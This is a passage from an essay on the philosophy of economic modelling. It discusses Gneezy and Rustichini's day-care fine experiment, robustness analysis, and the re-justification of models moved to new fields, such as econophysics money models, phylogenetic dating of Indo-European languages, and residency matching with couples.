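Musgrave argues that Friedman's dictum is false for all three kinds of assumption. If air has a negligible effect on the ball, then the negligibility assumption is true. A domain assumption that hardly ever holds makes a theory less significant, because the theory applies in fewer cases. A heuristic assumption is only a step toward a better theory, which is no more significant because a cruder version preceded it.

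Musgrave also conjectured that theorists under criticism may turn a negligibility assumption into a domain assumption, and then into a merely heuristic one, without anyone noticing. For example, an economist might say that guilt has no noticeable effect on whether people pay their taxes. When shown that it does, the economist replies that the model was only ever about people who feel no guilt. When shown that few such people exist, the economist calls the model a first step. Each reply may be reasonable, but the economist now claims much less than at the start.

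The same change can happen without any criticism when economists apply a model to a new subject. Suppose the full cost to a person of doing something is p + g, where p is the price and g is the embarrassment or guilt of doing it, expressed in money. For buying petrol, g is usually close to zero and stays there when the price rises, so economists can leave it out and write demand as a function of p alone. This negligibility assumption is harmless for petrol.

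Suppose an economist uses the same function to predict how often people will break a promise if they have to pay for breaking it. Here g may be larger than p, and it may change when p does. The assumption that g is negligible now limits where the theory applies. But the equation for petrol never included g, so a newcomer can't see that limit in the mathematics.

### A fine for late parents

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports a well-known experiment that tested this assumption at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over twenty weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon. Parents sometimes came late, and a teacher then had to wait with their children. The contract did not mention any consequences for lateness.

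For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late parents. At the start of the fifth week, six of the centres, chosen at random, posted a notice on the board that parents read every day, saying that anyone who came ten or more minutes late would pay 10 shekels per child (about $2.70 at the time) on top of the monthly bill. The other four centres had no fine and served as a comparison. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

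The fine was small but not trivial. Day care cost 1,400 shekels a month, and a babysitter earned between 15 and 20 shekels an hour. Parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was at least as much as a babysitter would have earned in that time.

A simple price model predicts that when parents are fined for being late, lateness will fall, or at worst stay the same, and that it will return to its old level when the fine ends. Let v be what being late is worth to a parent on a particular day, for example because it lets them finish a meeting. Let g be the guilt and f the fine. Without a fine, the parent is late when v is greater than g. With a fine, the parent is late only when v is greater than g + f. If g is 5 shekels and f is 10, the fine raises the threshold for being late from 5 shekels to 15, and removing it brings the threshold back to 5.

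These are the average numbers of late pickups per centre per week, calculated from the weekly counts:

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 (before the fine) | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 (first month of the fine) | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 (rest of the fine) | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 (after the fine) | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Both predictions failed. Lateness rose in all six centres with the fine, more than doubling overall, and it stayed high after the fine ended. The increase was far too large to be due to chance. Lateness had no significant trend in the other four centres.

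The sample was small, with ten day-care centres in one part of Haifa, and Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect. They expect that a very large fine would bring parents in on time. Their impression is that American centres, which often announce a large late fee at the start of the year, have few delays. When other researchers later described a similar centre in a survey, people answered that a fine would make them less likely to be late. Survey answers about a hypothetical fine are weaker evidence than parents' actual behaviour, but they are a reason not to treat the Haifa result as a general law.

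### The economist's reply

An economist can reply that the experiment refutes only a crude model, which assumes that the fine changes nothing except the price. A richer model can drop that assumption, and Gneezy and Rustichini themselves offer one in which everyone is perfectly rational and selfish.

In this model, parents don't know whether the owner is severe or mild. A severe owner might expel a child whose parents are late too often, while a mild owner can do nothing worse than charge a fine. Suppose being late once more is worth 15 shekels to a parent. The parent thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that it will lead to expulsion, which would cost them 1,000 shekels. The expected loss is 20 shekels, so the parent comes on time. Then the owner announces a fine of 10 shekels. The parent concludes that the owner is mild, and lateness worth 15 shekels now costs only 10. When the fine ends,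 the parent still believes the owner is mild and goes on being late.

Their other main explanation is based on social norms. At first, parents may have seen the teacher as a generous person whose patience they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they may have seen the extra care as a service they could buy as often as they liked. If guilt had deterred them as much as a 15-shekel charge, and the 10-shekel fine removed that guilt, the full cost of being late would have fallen from 15 shekels to 10.

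This explains the rise, but it doesn't easily explain the last four weeks. If parents' guilt came back when the fine ended, they should have been late less often. If it didn't, lateness had become free, so they should have been late even more often. Neither happened, perhaps because parents were already late whenever they had reason to be. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admit that using three norms to explain three facts isn't ideal. They conclude that they can't refute either explanation with their data.

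They find some support for the norms explanation in another experiment, in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Everyone received 60 shekels for taking part. One group got nothing more, while the others got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer. The group offered 0.1 shekels did worst, behind even the group offered nothing extra. Perhaps mentioning payment made people see the task as a poorly paid trade rather than a duty. But an information model could also explain this result, since people might have inferred from such a tiny reward that the answers hardly mattered to the researchers.

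### Strength or loss of content

Economists can take some pride in this flexibility, because a theory that nobody could adapt would be of little use in a new field. They didn't have to give up on the day-care centre when the first model failed, and the information model drew attention to a real omission in the contract, which didn't specify what would happen to parents who were late.

But the same flexibility makes the general theory hard to test. Once guilt can depend on the fine, parents are late when v is greater than f + g(f), and the modeller can choose the function g. Suppose g is 15 shekels without a fine. If a fine of 10 reduces g to 2, the total of fine and guilt falls to 12 and lateness goes up. If the fine reduces g to 5, lateness doesn't change, and if g stays at 15, lateness goes down. The claim that parents maximize something is compatible with all three results, so none of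 them is evidence for it.

Friedman would have agreed that this is a problem. He argued in his essay that economic theory must be more than tautologies to predict anything, and he warned that economists who found their hypotheses hard to test had been retreating into purely formal analysis. By his standard, an economist who adds a term for guilt after seeing the results should not then call the theory confirmed. After a failed prediction, as with the doubled bus fine, any of several assumptions may be at fault, so economists can nearly always find a term to add. This is a good reason to heed Mäki's warning against over-confidence.

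The richer model regains empirical content if it predicts something that competing models don't. Suppose a centre charges 10 shekels for each late pickup and also announces that a child collected late five times in a term will lose their place. In the information model, parents are late more often after a fine because they no longer fear anything worse. The announcement gives them something worse to fear, so they should become more careful from the start. But if parents treat the fine as the price of a service, they may willingly pay for four late pickups.

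Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) ran this useful kind of test in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*. They paid people in advance to do a laborious task. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Some people faced no fine for doing this, some had to pay their partner a small fine, and others had to pay a fine in proportion to the extra work. On average, all three groups kept the agreement equally well.

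A researcher who looked only at the averages would have wrongly concluded that fines make no difference, because the averages combined two opposite effects. As the price model predicts, the fines led more selfish people to break the agreement less often. But people who generally cared about others' interests broke it more often. In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter instead of the partner, so people could no longer think of it as compensation. The people who cared about others then kept the agreement more often.

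Kornhauser and colleagues take this as evidence that people break agreements more readily when they can see the fine as a price, and it is better evidence than another model fitted to the original data. It also suggests that anyone who wants to use the price model first needs to find out how many of the people concerned care about those they would let down. The comparison with the day-care centre is imperfect because the fine in Haifa went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing. If parents thought they were compensating the teacher, they were wrong.

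Flexibility is useful when economists use it to find the next test, but a claim they have already made loses content when they use flexibility to protect it. If a day-care owner had asked an economist beforehand whether to introduce a fine, the economist would probably have said it would help. That advice would still have been bad, even if a model built afterwards could explain the result.

### Deriving the same result in different ways

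It would be better to find the harmful assumptions before giving advice. One way to look for them is *robustness analysis*, which means trying to derive the same result under different assumptions to see whether it depends on any particular one.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, argue that much of theoretical economics consists of robustness analysis. They distinguish three kinds of assumption by their role in a model. *Substantial* assumptions describe the causes the modeller is interested in, and the modeller hopes they are true. *Galilean* assumptions set other causes aside, as when a physicist ignores friction. *Tractability* assumptions only make the mathematics manageable. Economists often have no realistic alternative to a tractability assumption, so they replace it with another false one.

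Their main example is a model that Paul Krugman published in 1991 to explain why industry gathers in one region. Krugman needed transport to be costly but didn't want to model a transport industry, so he assumed that part of every shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg. Later models used an ordinary transport charge instead, along with different assumptions about what consumers want. They gave the same main result, that industry gathers in one region if transport is cheap, large-scale production saves enough money and firms have enough power over their prices.

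A simpler case shows why the melting might not matter. Suppose a firm has a factory in one town and also wants to sell 1,000 lamps a year in another. A lamp costs $40 to make, and a second factory would cost an extra $15,000 a year. If a fifth of the lamps melt on the way, the firm has to make 1,250 to deliver 1,000, which wastes $10,000. If instead a haulier charges $10 a lamp, transport also costs $10,000. Either way, the firm is better off with one factory. If a third of the lamps melt, or if the haulier charges $20 a lamp, transport costs $20,000 and the firm should build the second factory. The decision depends on how much transport costs, so it makes no difference whether the modeller describes that cost as melting or as a haulier's charge.

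Agreement between models is stronger evidence when their false assumptions are false in different ways. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the real causes in a model are enough to produce its result, and a 30 percent chance that a given mathematical trick would produce it if they aren't. After one model gives the result, the probability that the causes are enough rises to about 77 percent. After a second model with an unrelated trick gives it too, the probability rises to about 92 percent. But if the second trick would produce the result whenever the first one does, the probability stays at about 77 percent.

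Ecology supplies a case where the second derivation is very different from the first. In the standard equations for predators and prey, with x prey and y predators,

x′ = rx − axy

y′ = bxy − my,

the numbers go up and down around an average of m/b prey and r/a predators. Let r and m both be 0.5, a be 0.01 and b be 0.001. The averages are then 500 prey and 50 predators. A poison that kills both kinds at an extra rate of 0.1 reduces r to 0.4 and raises m to 0.6, so the averages become 600 prey and 40 predators. The poison leaves more prey than before. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, point out that computer simulations of individual animals also show prey gaining on predators. Such simulations contain false assumptions too, but of quite another kind.

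Robustness analysis can also reveal that an assumption affects the result. Krugman's model ignores the cost of transporting farm goods. When later economists added a high cost, industry stayed spread out in cases where it would have gathered in one place in the original model. Kuorikoski and colleagues count this as progress because it identifies a cause the first model left out.

### What robustness can't show

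In 2011 the philosophers Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova objected that robustness analysis may help people discover hypotheses but doesn't confirm them. One of their reasons, as Kuorikoski and colleagues report it, is that modellers never replace every false assumption. The result may depend on the ones that remain, so nobody can say that the model has identified a real cause. The other reason is that the models are seldom independent, since economists take their alternative assumptions from the same toolbox.

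In *Robustness Redux*, Odenbaugh presents part of this problem as a dilemma. A modeller who replaces a worrying assumption with a true one has no need of robustness, but the worry remains if the replacement is also false.

Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that the first objection asks too much. Every model makes false assumptions, so if one were enough to disqualify a model, nobody could ever describe a cause. This reply seems right, and it weakens the dilemma. If two unrelated false assumptions lead to the same result, that is some reason to think neither is responsible for it.

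They take the worry about independence more seriously. They expect rivalry to help, because economists can build a reputation by showing that someone else's result breaks down. But they concede that robustness analysis cannot make up for a whole field never questioning its core assumptions. They also say that robustness cannot replace data and has value only when the substantial assumptions are reasonably realistic.

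One of Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's examples comes from auction theory. Suppose two people bid for a painting, and each values it at some amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. In one kind of auction, the higher bidder pays the other's bid. Each does best to bid their true value, so the seller receives the lower of the two values, which averages $33.33. In another kind, the higher bidder pays their own bid. Each then does best to bid half their value, so the seller receives half of the higher value, which also averages $33.33.

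Theorists have proved that many kinds of auction bring in the same average revenue, but the proof assumes that one bidder's valuation reveals nothing about another's. That may be roughly true when people bid on a painting for their living rooms, but it is false when they bid for the right to drill for oil, because they are all estimating the value of the same oil. Kuorikoski and colleagues answer that this is no counterexample, since economists know that the theorem depends on the assumption. That is fair, but economists know this because somebody tried changing the assumption. When a model has just arrived in a new field, people may not yet have tried changing the assumption that matters there.

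The price model of lateness is a good example. It predicts that a fine will never increase lateness, and this holds whether parents value their time at 5 shekels an hour or 500, whether there are ten parents or ten thousand, and whether they feel a lot of guilt or none. An economist could publish a dozen versions with the same prediction. But every version assumes that the fine leaves guilt and fear unchanged, and in Haifa all of them would have been wrong.

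### Evidence that an assumption is harmless

The most convincing evidence that a false assumption does no harm is a derivation that works without it. For example, the voting cycles that Kuorikoski and Lehtinen discuss arise whatever voters' motives are, so a false assumption about those motives can't undermine the result.

When the result depends on a false assumption, modellers should ask specialists in the new field what to replace it with. An economist looking for alternatives will naturally think of another utility function. A day-care teacher might have suggested that parents come on time because they would be embarrassed to keep her waiting. The model would then have included embarrassment, and somebody might have asked how a fine would affect it.

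Researchers also need to measure, in the new field itself, the effect of whatever the model leaves out. They can't learn how guilt affects parents by studying the petrol market. They could compare cases where the missing factor should be strong with cases where it should be weak. For example, they could introduce the same fine for lateness at centres where parents know the teachers well and at centres where they hardly know them. If lateness fell by the same amount in both, that would be good evidence that guilt towards the teacher is negligible there. If it fell only where parents hardly know the teachers, the researchers would have found one of the model's limits.

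These comparisons are much stronger evidence if the modeller says in advance which results would show that the assumption does harm. They are also stronger if they cover the range in which people will use the model. A fine of 200 shekels might well reduce lateness, but that wouldn't show that a fine of 10 does.

Tests of this kind can do lasting harm. The six centres in Haifa ended their fine after twelve weeks, and four weeks later parents were still late more than twice as often as before the fine. An owner who is unsure about the price model would do better to try the fine at one centre first.

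## What must be justified again when a model changes fields

An economist who predicts late pickups at a day-care centre from a theory of shopping thinks that parents, like shoppers, weigh a cost against a benefit. Scientists sometimes move a model to a new field without believing that its old and new subjects behave alike in this way. Physicists have used the mathematics of colliding gas molecules to explain why some people have much more money than others, and another team used a method for tracing viruses to look for where a family of languages began.

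Bradley and Thébault (2019), in *Models on the Move*, argue that these two ways of moving a model need different defences.

### Extending a model and migrating it

Researchers *extend* a model when they keep its meaning and apply it to more things. Economists who explain why cities form, for example, treat a firm choosing a location as the same sort of agent as a firm choosing a price. *Model migration* means moving a model to a new field by changing what its terms stand for, such as using the variable for a molecule's energy to represent a person's money.

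Researchers in a model's original field have usually worked out where its idealizations are harmless. Bradley and Thébault compare this knowledge to a certificate that lists the model's permitted uses. Someone who extends a model tries to add uses to the existing certificate, while someone who migrates it needs a new one, because the old reasons are about things that don't exist in the new field. They call getting this new certificate "re-sanctioning". A plainer term is *re-justification*, which means giving new reasons, in the new field, for each idealization the model relies on.

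Their main example comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's 1872 model of a gas, which assumes that molecules collide only two at a time. In a very dense gas, three or more molecules often collide at once, and in a very thin gas they hardly collide at all. The gases that physicists usually study on earth lie between these extremes, so they can safely ignore collisions of three or more molecules.

In the economic version of the model, people trade only in pairs. Economists can't defend this by pointing to the density of traders, but they may be able to argue that larger deals break down into payments between two parties. When someone buys a house with a loan, for example, the bank pays the buyer and the buyer pays the seller. Physicists can't use this argument for gases, because the motion of three interacting molecules is generally chaotic. Bradley and Thébault offer the argument only as a possibility.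 It suits payments better than decisions, since the buyer won't agree to pay the seller unless the bank agrees to lend.

Mäki wanted economists who expand into other fields to look for ontological unification, a cause that the old and new subjects share. Bradley and Thébault think this is a reasonable demand on people who extend a model but the wrong one for people who migrate it. The physicists never claimed that gases and economies have a common cause, so the lack of one is no objection. But because they claim no common cause, a century of successful experiments on gases is no evidence about money, and all the evidence has to come from economies.

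On this account, whether modellers are extending a model or migrating it depends on what they believe. Augustin Fresnel applied the mathematics of waves in fluids to light because he thought light travelled through a fluid called the ether, so he was extending the model. If he had used the same equations without believing in the ether, he would have been migrating it. There is no ether, but the wave equations remained useful, so a model can remain useful after the original reason for moving it fails, if somebody finds a better one. Some cases fit neither description. Harold Hotelling pointed out from the start that his model of competing sellers also applied to political parties, so nobody had to move it.

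The philosopher Paul Humphreys sets a stricter standard. According to Herfeld's *Model Transfer in Science*, he thinks that scientists often transfer a template between fields, a piece of mathematics without any subject matter. They derive the template from a set of construction assumptions, and they are justified in using it in a new field only if those assumptions are true there. Matching the data isn't enough, because different assumptions can lead to the same result. Bradley and Thébault would also accept an assumption that is false in the new field, if someone shows that it does no harm. Their standard seems more realistic, since even the gas model would fail a test that required every assumption to be true. But Humphreys's warning about matching the data matters a great deal for the model of money.

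### Money as colliding molecules

In the simplest version of the model, two people meet at random, pool all their money and divide it at random. If they hold 30 and 70 and the draw gives the first person a fifth of the pool, they leave with 20 and 80. The process then repeats with another pair. The total amount of money stays the same, as total energy does when molecules collide.

After many meetings, the share of people at each level of money stops changing, though individuals go on gaining and losing. Pairs with 30 and 70 sometimes become pairs with 20 and 80, and the opposite also happens. Both changes are equally likely, because people divide a pool of 100 in the same way whoever brought the money. The changes therefore cancel out if the two kinds of pair are equally common. If P(m) is the share of people with an amount m, this means

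P(30) × P(70) = P(20) × P(80),

and the same must hold for any other two pairs with equal totals. Only an exponential distribution satisfies this:

P(m) = (1/T) e^(−m/T).

Here T is the average amount of money per person. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, call it the temperature of the economy because it has the same place in their formula as temperature has in the formula for a gas.

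The distribution is very unequal. If the average is 50, half the people have less than 35, about 5 percent have more than 150, and the richest tenth hold a third of the money. Everyone may have started with 50, and no one is cleverer or thriftier than anyone else.

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko ran simulations with other trading rules. In one, a randomly chosen loser paid a randomly chosen winner one unit of money. In another, the payment was a random fraction of the average holding. If the loser couldn't afford to pay, the trade didn't take place. They expected readers to object that trading in pairs belongs to a medieval market, so they also added firms that borrow money, hire workers and sell products. They got the same exponential distribution each time.

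These variations are a form of robustness analysis. They show that the result doesn't depend on these details of a trade, but it does depend on whether trades are reversible. Suppose instead that the loser always pays a third of what they have. If two people have 30 and 70 and the first loses, they then have 20 and 80. If the second person loses the next trade, they have about 47 and 53, so the second trade hasn't undone the first. Under this rule, very few people have almost nothing, and the distribution is no longer exponential.

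Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's rules assume in effect that the size of a payment doesn't depend on how much money the payer has, as long as they can afford it. Yakovenko, in *Statistical Mechanics Approach to Econophysics*, defends this by saying that rich and poor people pay the same price for the same product, especially on the internet. This is a proper attempt to justify the assumption again, since it appeals to a fact about shops rather than gases. It is only partly convincing, because rich people also buy more products and more expensive ones.

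### What the model fits

Yakovenko reports that an exponential curve closely fits American tax returns for 1997 up to an income of about $120,000, which covers 97 percent of the population. The incomes of the top 3 percent follow a power law, which falls much more slowly, so very high incomes are far more common than under an exponential curve. Between 1983 and 2001, the lower part kept the same shape once he adjusted for the rise in average income. The top group's share of all income rose from 4 percent in 1983 to 20 percent in 2000. British personal wealth in 1996 shows a similar pattern, with an exponential curve for about 90 percent of the population.

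This is an impressive fit for a model with one adjustable number. But the model describes money, while the American data measure income and the British data measure wealth. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko themselves warned readers not to confuse money with wealth. If someone buys a coat worth $20 for $20, their money falls by $20 but their wealth doesn't change. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out that in models where wealth itself changes hands, one person gains and the other loses every time, so the loser must have made some kind of mistake by trading.

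Yakovenko would like to test the model on bank balances, which are much closer to what it describes, but he says researchers have not been able to get the data. He suggests that people in the lower part of the wealth distribution own little besides money, so their wealth may follow the distribution of money. That could be true, and bank records could test it, but it wouldn't explain the figures for income.

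The mismatch with income goes beyond labels, because the model predicts the wrong shape for the income distribution. A person's income is what they receive over a period, which can be added up inside the model. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023), a review of such models, describes a study that did this and found that incomes followed a bell curve, as one would expect when each income is the sum of many random receipts. The exponential curve that fits the tax returns is the model's prediction for a different quantity.

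A model without any trading can also easily produce an exponential distribution of income. Suppose that everyone starts work on an income of zero and gets a raise of $2,000 every year, and that each year 5 percent of workers, chosen at random, retire and are replaced by beginners. The number of people at each income is then 5 percent lower than the number one step below, so incomes follow an exponential curve with an average of $38,000. This model is no more realistic than colliding molecules, but it produces the same curve for a different reason. Humphreys's warning applies here, because tax returns that confirm the shape of the curve can't show which construction produced it.

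### Conservation, production and trading in pairs

In 2006 four economists sympathetic to the physicists' project published a critique, "Worrying trends in econophysics". Ormerod, one of the four, revisited it in *Ten years after "Worrying trends in econophysics"* (2016). The economists objected that models of exchange leave out production, the process that makes economies grow. Everyone in a growing economy can become richer at once, but the molecules in a sealed box can't all gain energy. They also complained that physicists confused transactions with income. They concluded that such models ignore "absolutely fundamental features of economic reality", so any agreement with the data is spurious.

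Yakovenko answers that production doesn't affect the conservation of money. A farmer who grows coffee beans doesn't create any banknotes, and when someone buys the beans, the buyer's money falls by exactly as much as the farmer's rises. The critics accepted that transactions conserve money in this sense. Yakovenko's model tracks only the payments, not the beans, and he sees no reason why the distribution of money should depend on what people produce.

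This is a good answer as a claim about money, but the evidence concerns income and wealth, which do depend on production. Wages are payments for producing things, and a new factory is wealth that didn't exist before. The physicists' defence of the model as a description of money therefore doesn't apply to the data they use to support it.

Even money isn't strictly conserved. Central banks create it, and so do ordinary banks when they lend. Yakovenko deals with loans by counting debt as negative money, so when someone borrows $100, the cash and the debt cancel out and the total doesn't change. In a simulation where the average holding was 1,000 and people could owe up to 800, the distribution was still exponential, but the temperature rose to 1,800, so debt increased inequality.

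He compares a central bank adding money to a low flame heating a kettle. The kettle keeps gaining energy, but slowly enough to have a definite temperature at every moment. Similarly, a central bank can add money without disturbing the distribution much if it does so slowly compared with the time the distribution takes to settle.

Economists can learn from this what to measure, but also that the details of trade matter after all. In Drăgulescu and Yakovenko's simulations, the economy took far longer to settle when each payment was one unit than when payments were larger. The trading rule affects how long the distribution takes to settle, though not its final shape, and assuming conservation is harmless only if that time is short. Checking this would require finding out how large people's payments are compared with their savings and how fast the money supply grows, which are both ordinary questions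 for an economist.

The critics overlooked the assumption that Bradley and Thébault consider most important, that people trade in pairs. Economists often make this assumption in their own models, so it didn't strike the critics as odd. Someone who knew how carefully physicists justify assuming pairwise interactions in gases would have been more likely to ask what justifies the assumption for people.

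Later modellers have changed the rules to fit the data better. Suppose each person sets aside half of their money before a trade. The people with 30 and 70 keep 15 and 35 and pool the remaining 50. If the first person gets a fifth of the pool, they end up with 25 and 75. When people save like this, hardly anyone is left with nothing. If some people save almost everything and others almost nothing, the top of the distribution follows a power law, as in the tax returns.

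*Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* criticizes this approach because a modeller who can choose how thrift varies across the population can produce nearly any distribution of money, and then has to explain why thrift varies in that way. The review describes a 2005 model by Ian Wright as more promising, though few researchers have followed it up. In Wright's model, people can be employers, employees or unemployed. Employers pay wages, employees spend them on what employers produce, and people with money hire the unemployed. Everyone starts out equal, but classes soon form. The employees' wealth follows an exponential curve and the employers' wealth follows a power law. By including employment, which has no counterpart in a gas, Wright got both parts of the distribution without choosing them in advance.

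How much this matters depends on what people use the model for. If they want to know whether chance alone can produce a great deal of inequality among equal people, the original model is enough, and production doesn't matter. But the review also draws a policy lesson, suggesting that progressive taxes have limited effect and that reducing inequality below its natural level may require large-scale redistribution of wealth. A tax may change how much people work, and a government may spend the revenue on schools, but the model includes neither work nor schools.

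The models give conflicting results about taxes. The review cites studies in which the government takes a fixed fraction of every exchange and shares it out equally, and the distribution stays exponential. Drăgulescu and Yakovenko found that a similar tax changes the shape of the distribution and moves people away from zero. Anyone advising on taxes needs to know which result applies to actual taxpayers, and the analogy with gases doesn't help determine that.

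Physicists continue to extend these models. *A New Model for the Income Distribution* (2026) lets the modeller vary temperature, gets a different power law for the rich at each temperature, and concludes that no single exponent describes inequality everywhere. Ormerod wrote in 2016 that the field had added to scientific knowledge but still had little influence on economists or policy makers, partly because physicists didn't know the economic literature.

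### From viruses to languages

Half the people in the world speak an Indo-European language, such as Hindi, Russian, English or Irish. These languages descend from one language that nobody wrote down, and scholars have long argued about where people spoke it. One theory is that its speakers lived on the Pontic steppe, the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas, and began to spread about 6,000 years ago after they had domesticated the horse. Another is that they lived in Anatolia, in modern Turkey, and that the language spread with farming from about 9,000 years ago. Most historical linguists favoured the steppe, according to the Max Planck Society's *Indo-European languages originate in Anatolia* (2012).

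Biologists had meanwhile developed a way to trace outbreaks of bird flu and rabies. They compare the genes of virus samples from different places. Samples with similar genes probably had a recent common ancestor, so a computer can work out which family trees are likely. If it also has a model of how viruses move, it can estimate where and when the outbreak began.

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a tree, given the data, is proportional to

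(probability of the data if the tree is right) × (probability of the tree before seeing the data).

There are far too many possible trees to check them all, so the computer samples them, visiting probable trees more often than improbable ones.

In *Mapping the Origins and Expansion of the Indo-European Language Family*, Bouckaert, Lemey and colleagues (2012) applied this method to 103 ancient and modern languages, using basic vocabulary in place of genes. The English "night", the French "nuit" and the German "Nacht" are cognates, meaning they come from the same ancestral word. The model treats the gain and loss of cognates in a language much as the original treats mutations in a virus. The team first tried it on the Romance languages, and it correctly placed their origin in Rome. For the whole Indo-European family, it gave what they called "decisive support" to Anatolia over the steppe as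 the place of origin.

A very high probability from such a model is less decisive than it sounds, because the computer calculates it assuming that the model is right. Suppose the model gives Anatolia a probability of 99.9 percent against the steppe, but there is a one in five chance that a wrong assumption makes the result worthless. Someone who started out undecided should then be about 90 percent sure of Anatolia. To become more confident, they would have to examine the assumptions, since running the computer for longer wouldn't help.

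### Borrowed words and recorded ancestors

Linguists objected to the new model because languages borrow words from their neighbours, as English borrowed thousands from French. A method that treats borrowed words as inherited will make two languages look more closely related than they are. The linguist Paul Heggarty, who had doubted since 2006 whether such methods suit languages at all, also noted that sounds and word structure are a more reliable guide to ancestry than vocabulary.

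Borrowing can make two languages seem to have separated more recently than they did, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose that a language replaces its basic words at a rate of r per thousand years. Two languages that separated t thousand years ago then still share a fraction e^(−2rt) of those words, because both have been changing. If r is 0.1 and they share 30 percent, they separated about 6,000 years ago. If one then borrows from the other until they share 40 percent, the same formula gives a separation only about 4,600 years ago.

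Bouckaert and colleagues knew about this problem, so they removed known borrowings from their data and ran simulations to show that the method still works if not too many borrowings remain. Bradley and Thébault regard this as a good example of re-justification. The team couldn't appeal to facts about viruses, so they looked for reasons in the history of languages. Some of them had trained as linguists. By 2014 Heggarty had become much more favourable. He accepted that they had taken pains to answer the critics, and that the results still pointed to Anatolia when they changed the data and the settings.

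In the simplified calculation, undetected borrowing makes a language family look younger. The Anatolian theory needs an older family than the steppe theory does, so borrowing alone wouldn't explain why the model preferred Anatolia. Borrowing was the objection linguists raised most readily, and it was a fair one, but it doesn't clearly favour their side.

Another assumption, that samples sit at the tips of the family tree's branches, can push the date the other way. This is reasonable for viruses, since a sample from one sick animal is seldom the direct ancestor of the others. But some recorded languages are ancestors of living ones, as Latin is of French.

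Suppose that French still has 82 percent of the basic words of the Latin that people spoke 2,000 years ago. If French descends directly from that Latin, the changes took 2,000 years, and r is about 0.1 per thousand years. But if the computer puts Latin on a side branch that split from the line leading to French 500 years earlier, the same differences are spread over 3,000 years of change, 2,500 on the French line and 500 on the Latin line. The estimate of r then falls to about 0.067, and two languages that share 30 percent of their words seem to have separated about 9,000 years ago instead of 6,000.

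With these invented numbers, a single misplaced ancestor moves the estimate from the steppe theory's date to the Anatolian theory's. In 2015 Chang and others added known ancestry relations to an analysis of this kind and reached a different answer from Bouckaert's team. Heggarty's favourable verdict of 2014 did not settle the question, and linguists and ancient-DNA specialists were still publishing new work on it between 2023 and 2025.

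The model's assumptions about movement must also be justified again. The virus method treats movement as a random walk, in which a lineage is as likely to move one way as another. Suppose three languages split from the same ancestor at the same time, and their speakers now live 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kilometres west of a mountain. If each group moved at random, the best guess for the homeland is the average, 2,000 kilometres west of the mountain. But if all three groups were moving west in search of pasture, the homeland may have been at the mountain.

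The test on the Romance languages might not reveal this fault, because their speakers live on both sides of Rome, with Portuguese to the west and Romanian to the east. A harder test would use a family whose speakers are known to have moved mostly in one direction. To choose such a family, the modellers would need someone who knows the history.

### Doctors who apply as couples

Job markets offer a simpler example that shows exactly where a proof stops working. In the United States, new doctors and hospitals rank each other, and a central clearinghouse uses the rankings to match them. A matching is *stable* if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Doctors and hospitals have a reason to ignore an unstable matching and make private deals.

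If every doctor applies alone, a stable matching always exists and is simple to find. Each doctor applies to their favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to the number of its posts, and rejects the others, who apply to the next hospital on their lists. This continues until no rejected doctor has a hospital left to try. If a doctor would prefer some hospital to the one they ended up with, they have already applied there and been turned down for people the hospital liked better. Hospitals only replace an applicant with one they prefer, so that hospital still prefers the doctors it has.

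The proof assumes that a doctor's opinion of a post doesn't depend on where anybody else goes. That is false for a married couple who want to live in the same place. Suppose two hospitals, City and Valley, have one post each. Dan and Eve are a couple, and they will come only if Dan works at City and Eve at Valley. Fay is single and prefers City to Valley. City prefers Dan to Fay, and Valley prefers Fay to Eve.

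| Matching | Why it is unstable |
|---|---|
| Dan at City, Eve at Valley | Fay has no post, and Valley would rather have her than Eve |
| Fay at Valley, City empty | Fay would rather be at City, which has a free post |
| Fay at City, Valley empty | City would rather have Dan, and Valley has a free post for Eve |
| Both posts empty | Fay and either hospital would gain from a match |

No other acceptable matching is possible, so no stable one exists. One couple is enough to break the theorem.

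The organizers can't tell from this whether couples will cause trouble in practice, because the example depends on a particular pattern of preferences that a market with thousands of doctors may or may not contain. They can find out only by working with the lists that doctors and hospitals submit. They also need to know that couples are applying at all, which they could learn from any hospital administrator but not from the mathematics.

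### Who finds the assumption that matters

The cases differ in who was likely to notice a doubtful assumption and in what it would take to settle the doubt.

| Assumption in the new field | Who is well placed to question it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Money is conserved | Economists | How fast money grows compared with how fast its distribution settles |
| People trade in pairs | Someone who knows how physicists justify this for gases | Whether larger deals break down into separate payments |
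| Languages inherit their basic words | Linguists | Simulations with realistic amounts of borrowing |
| Recorded languages sit at the tips of the tree | Historians of language | Known lines of descent, such as Latin to French |
| Each doctor chooses alone | Anyone who runs a match | The lists that couples and hospitals submit |

Specialists in the new field are the natural people to ask about most of these assumptions. Humphreys holds that scientists need only knowledge of the new field to reuse a formal template, but the assumption about trading in pairs is a reason to doubt this. Economists who knew their subject well missed it because they make the same assumption themselves. A physicist could have told them that a model of a gas depends heavily on this assumption, and that the assumption fails when the gas is too dense. So modellers also need some knowledge of the old field, mainly about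 which idealizations its models depended on most.

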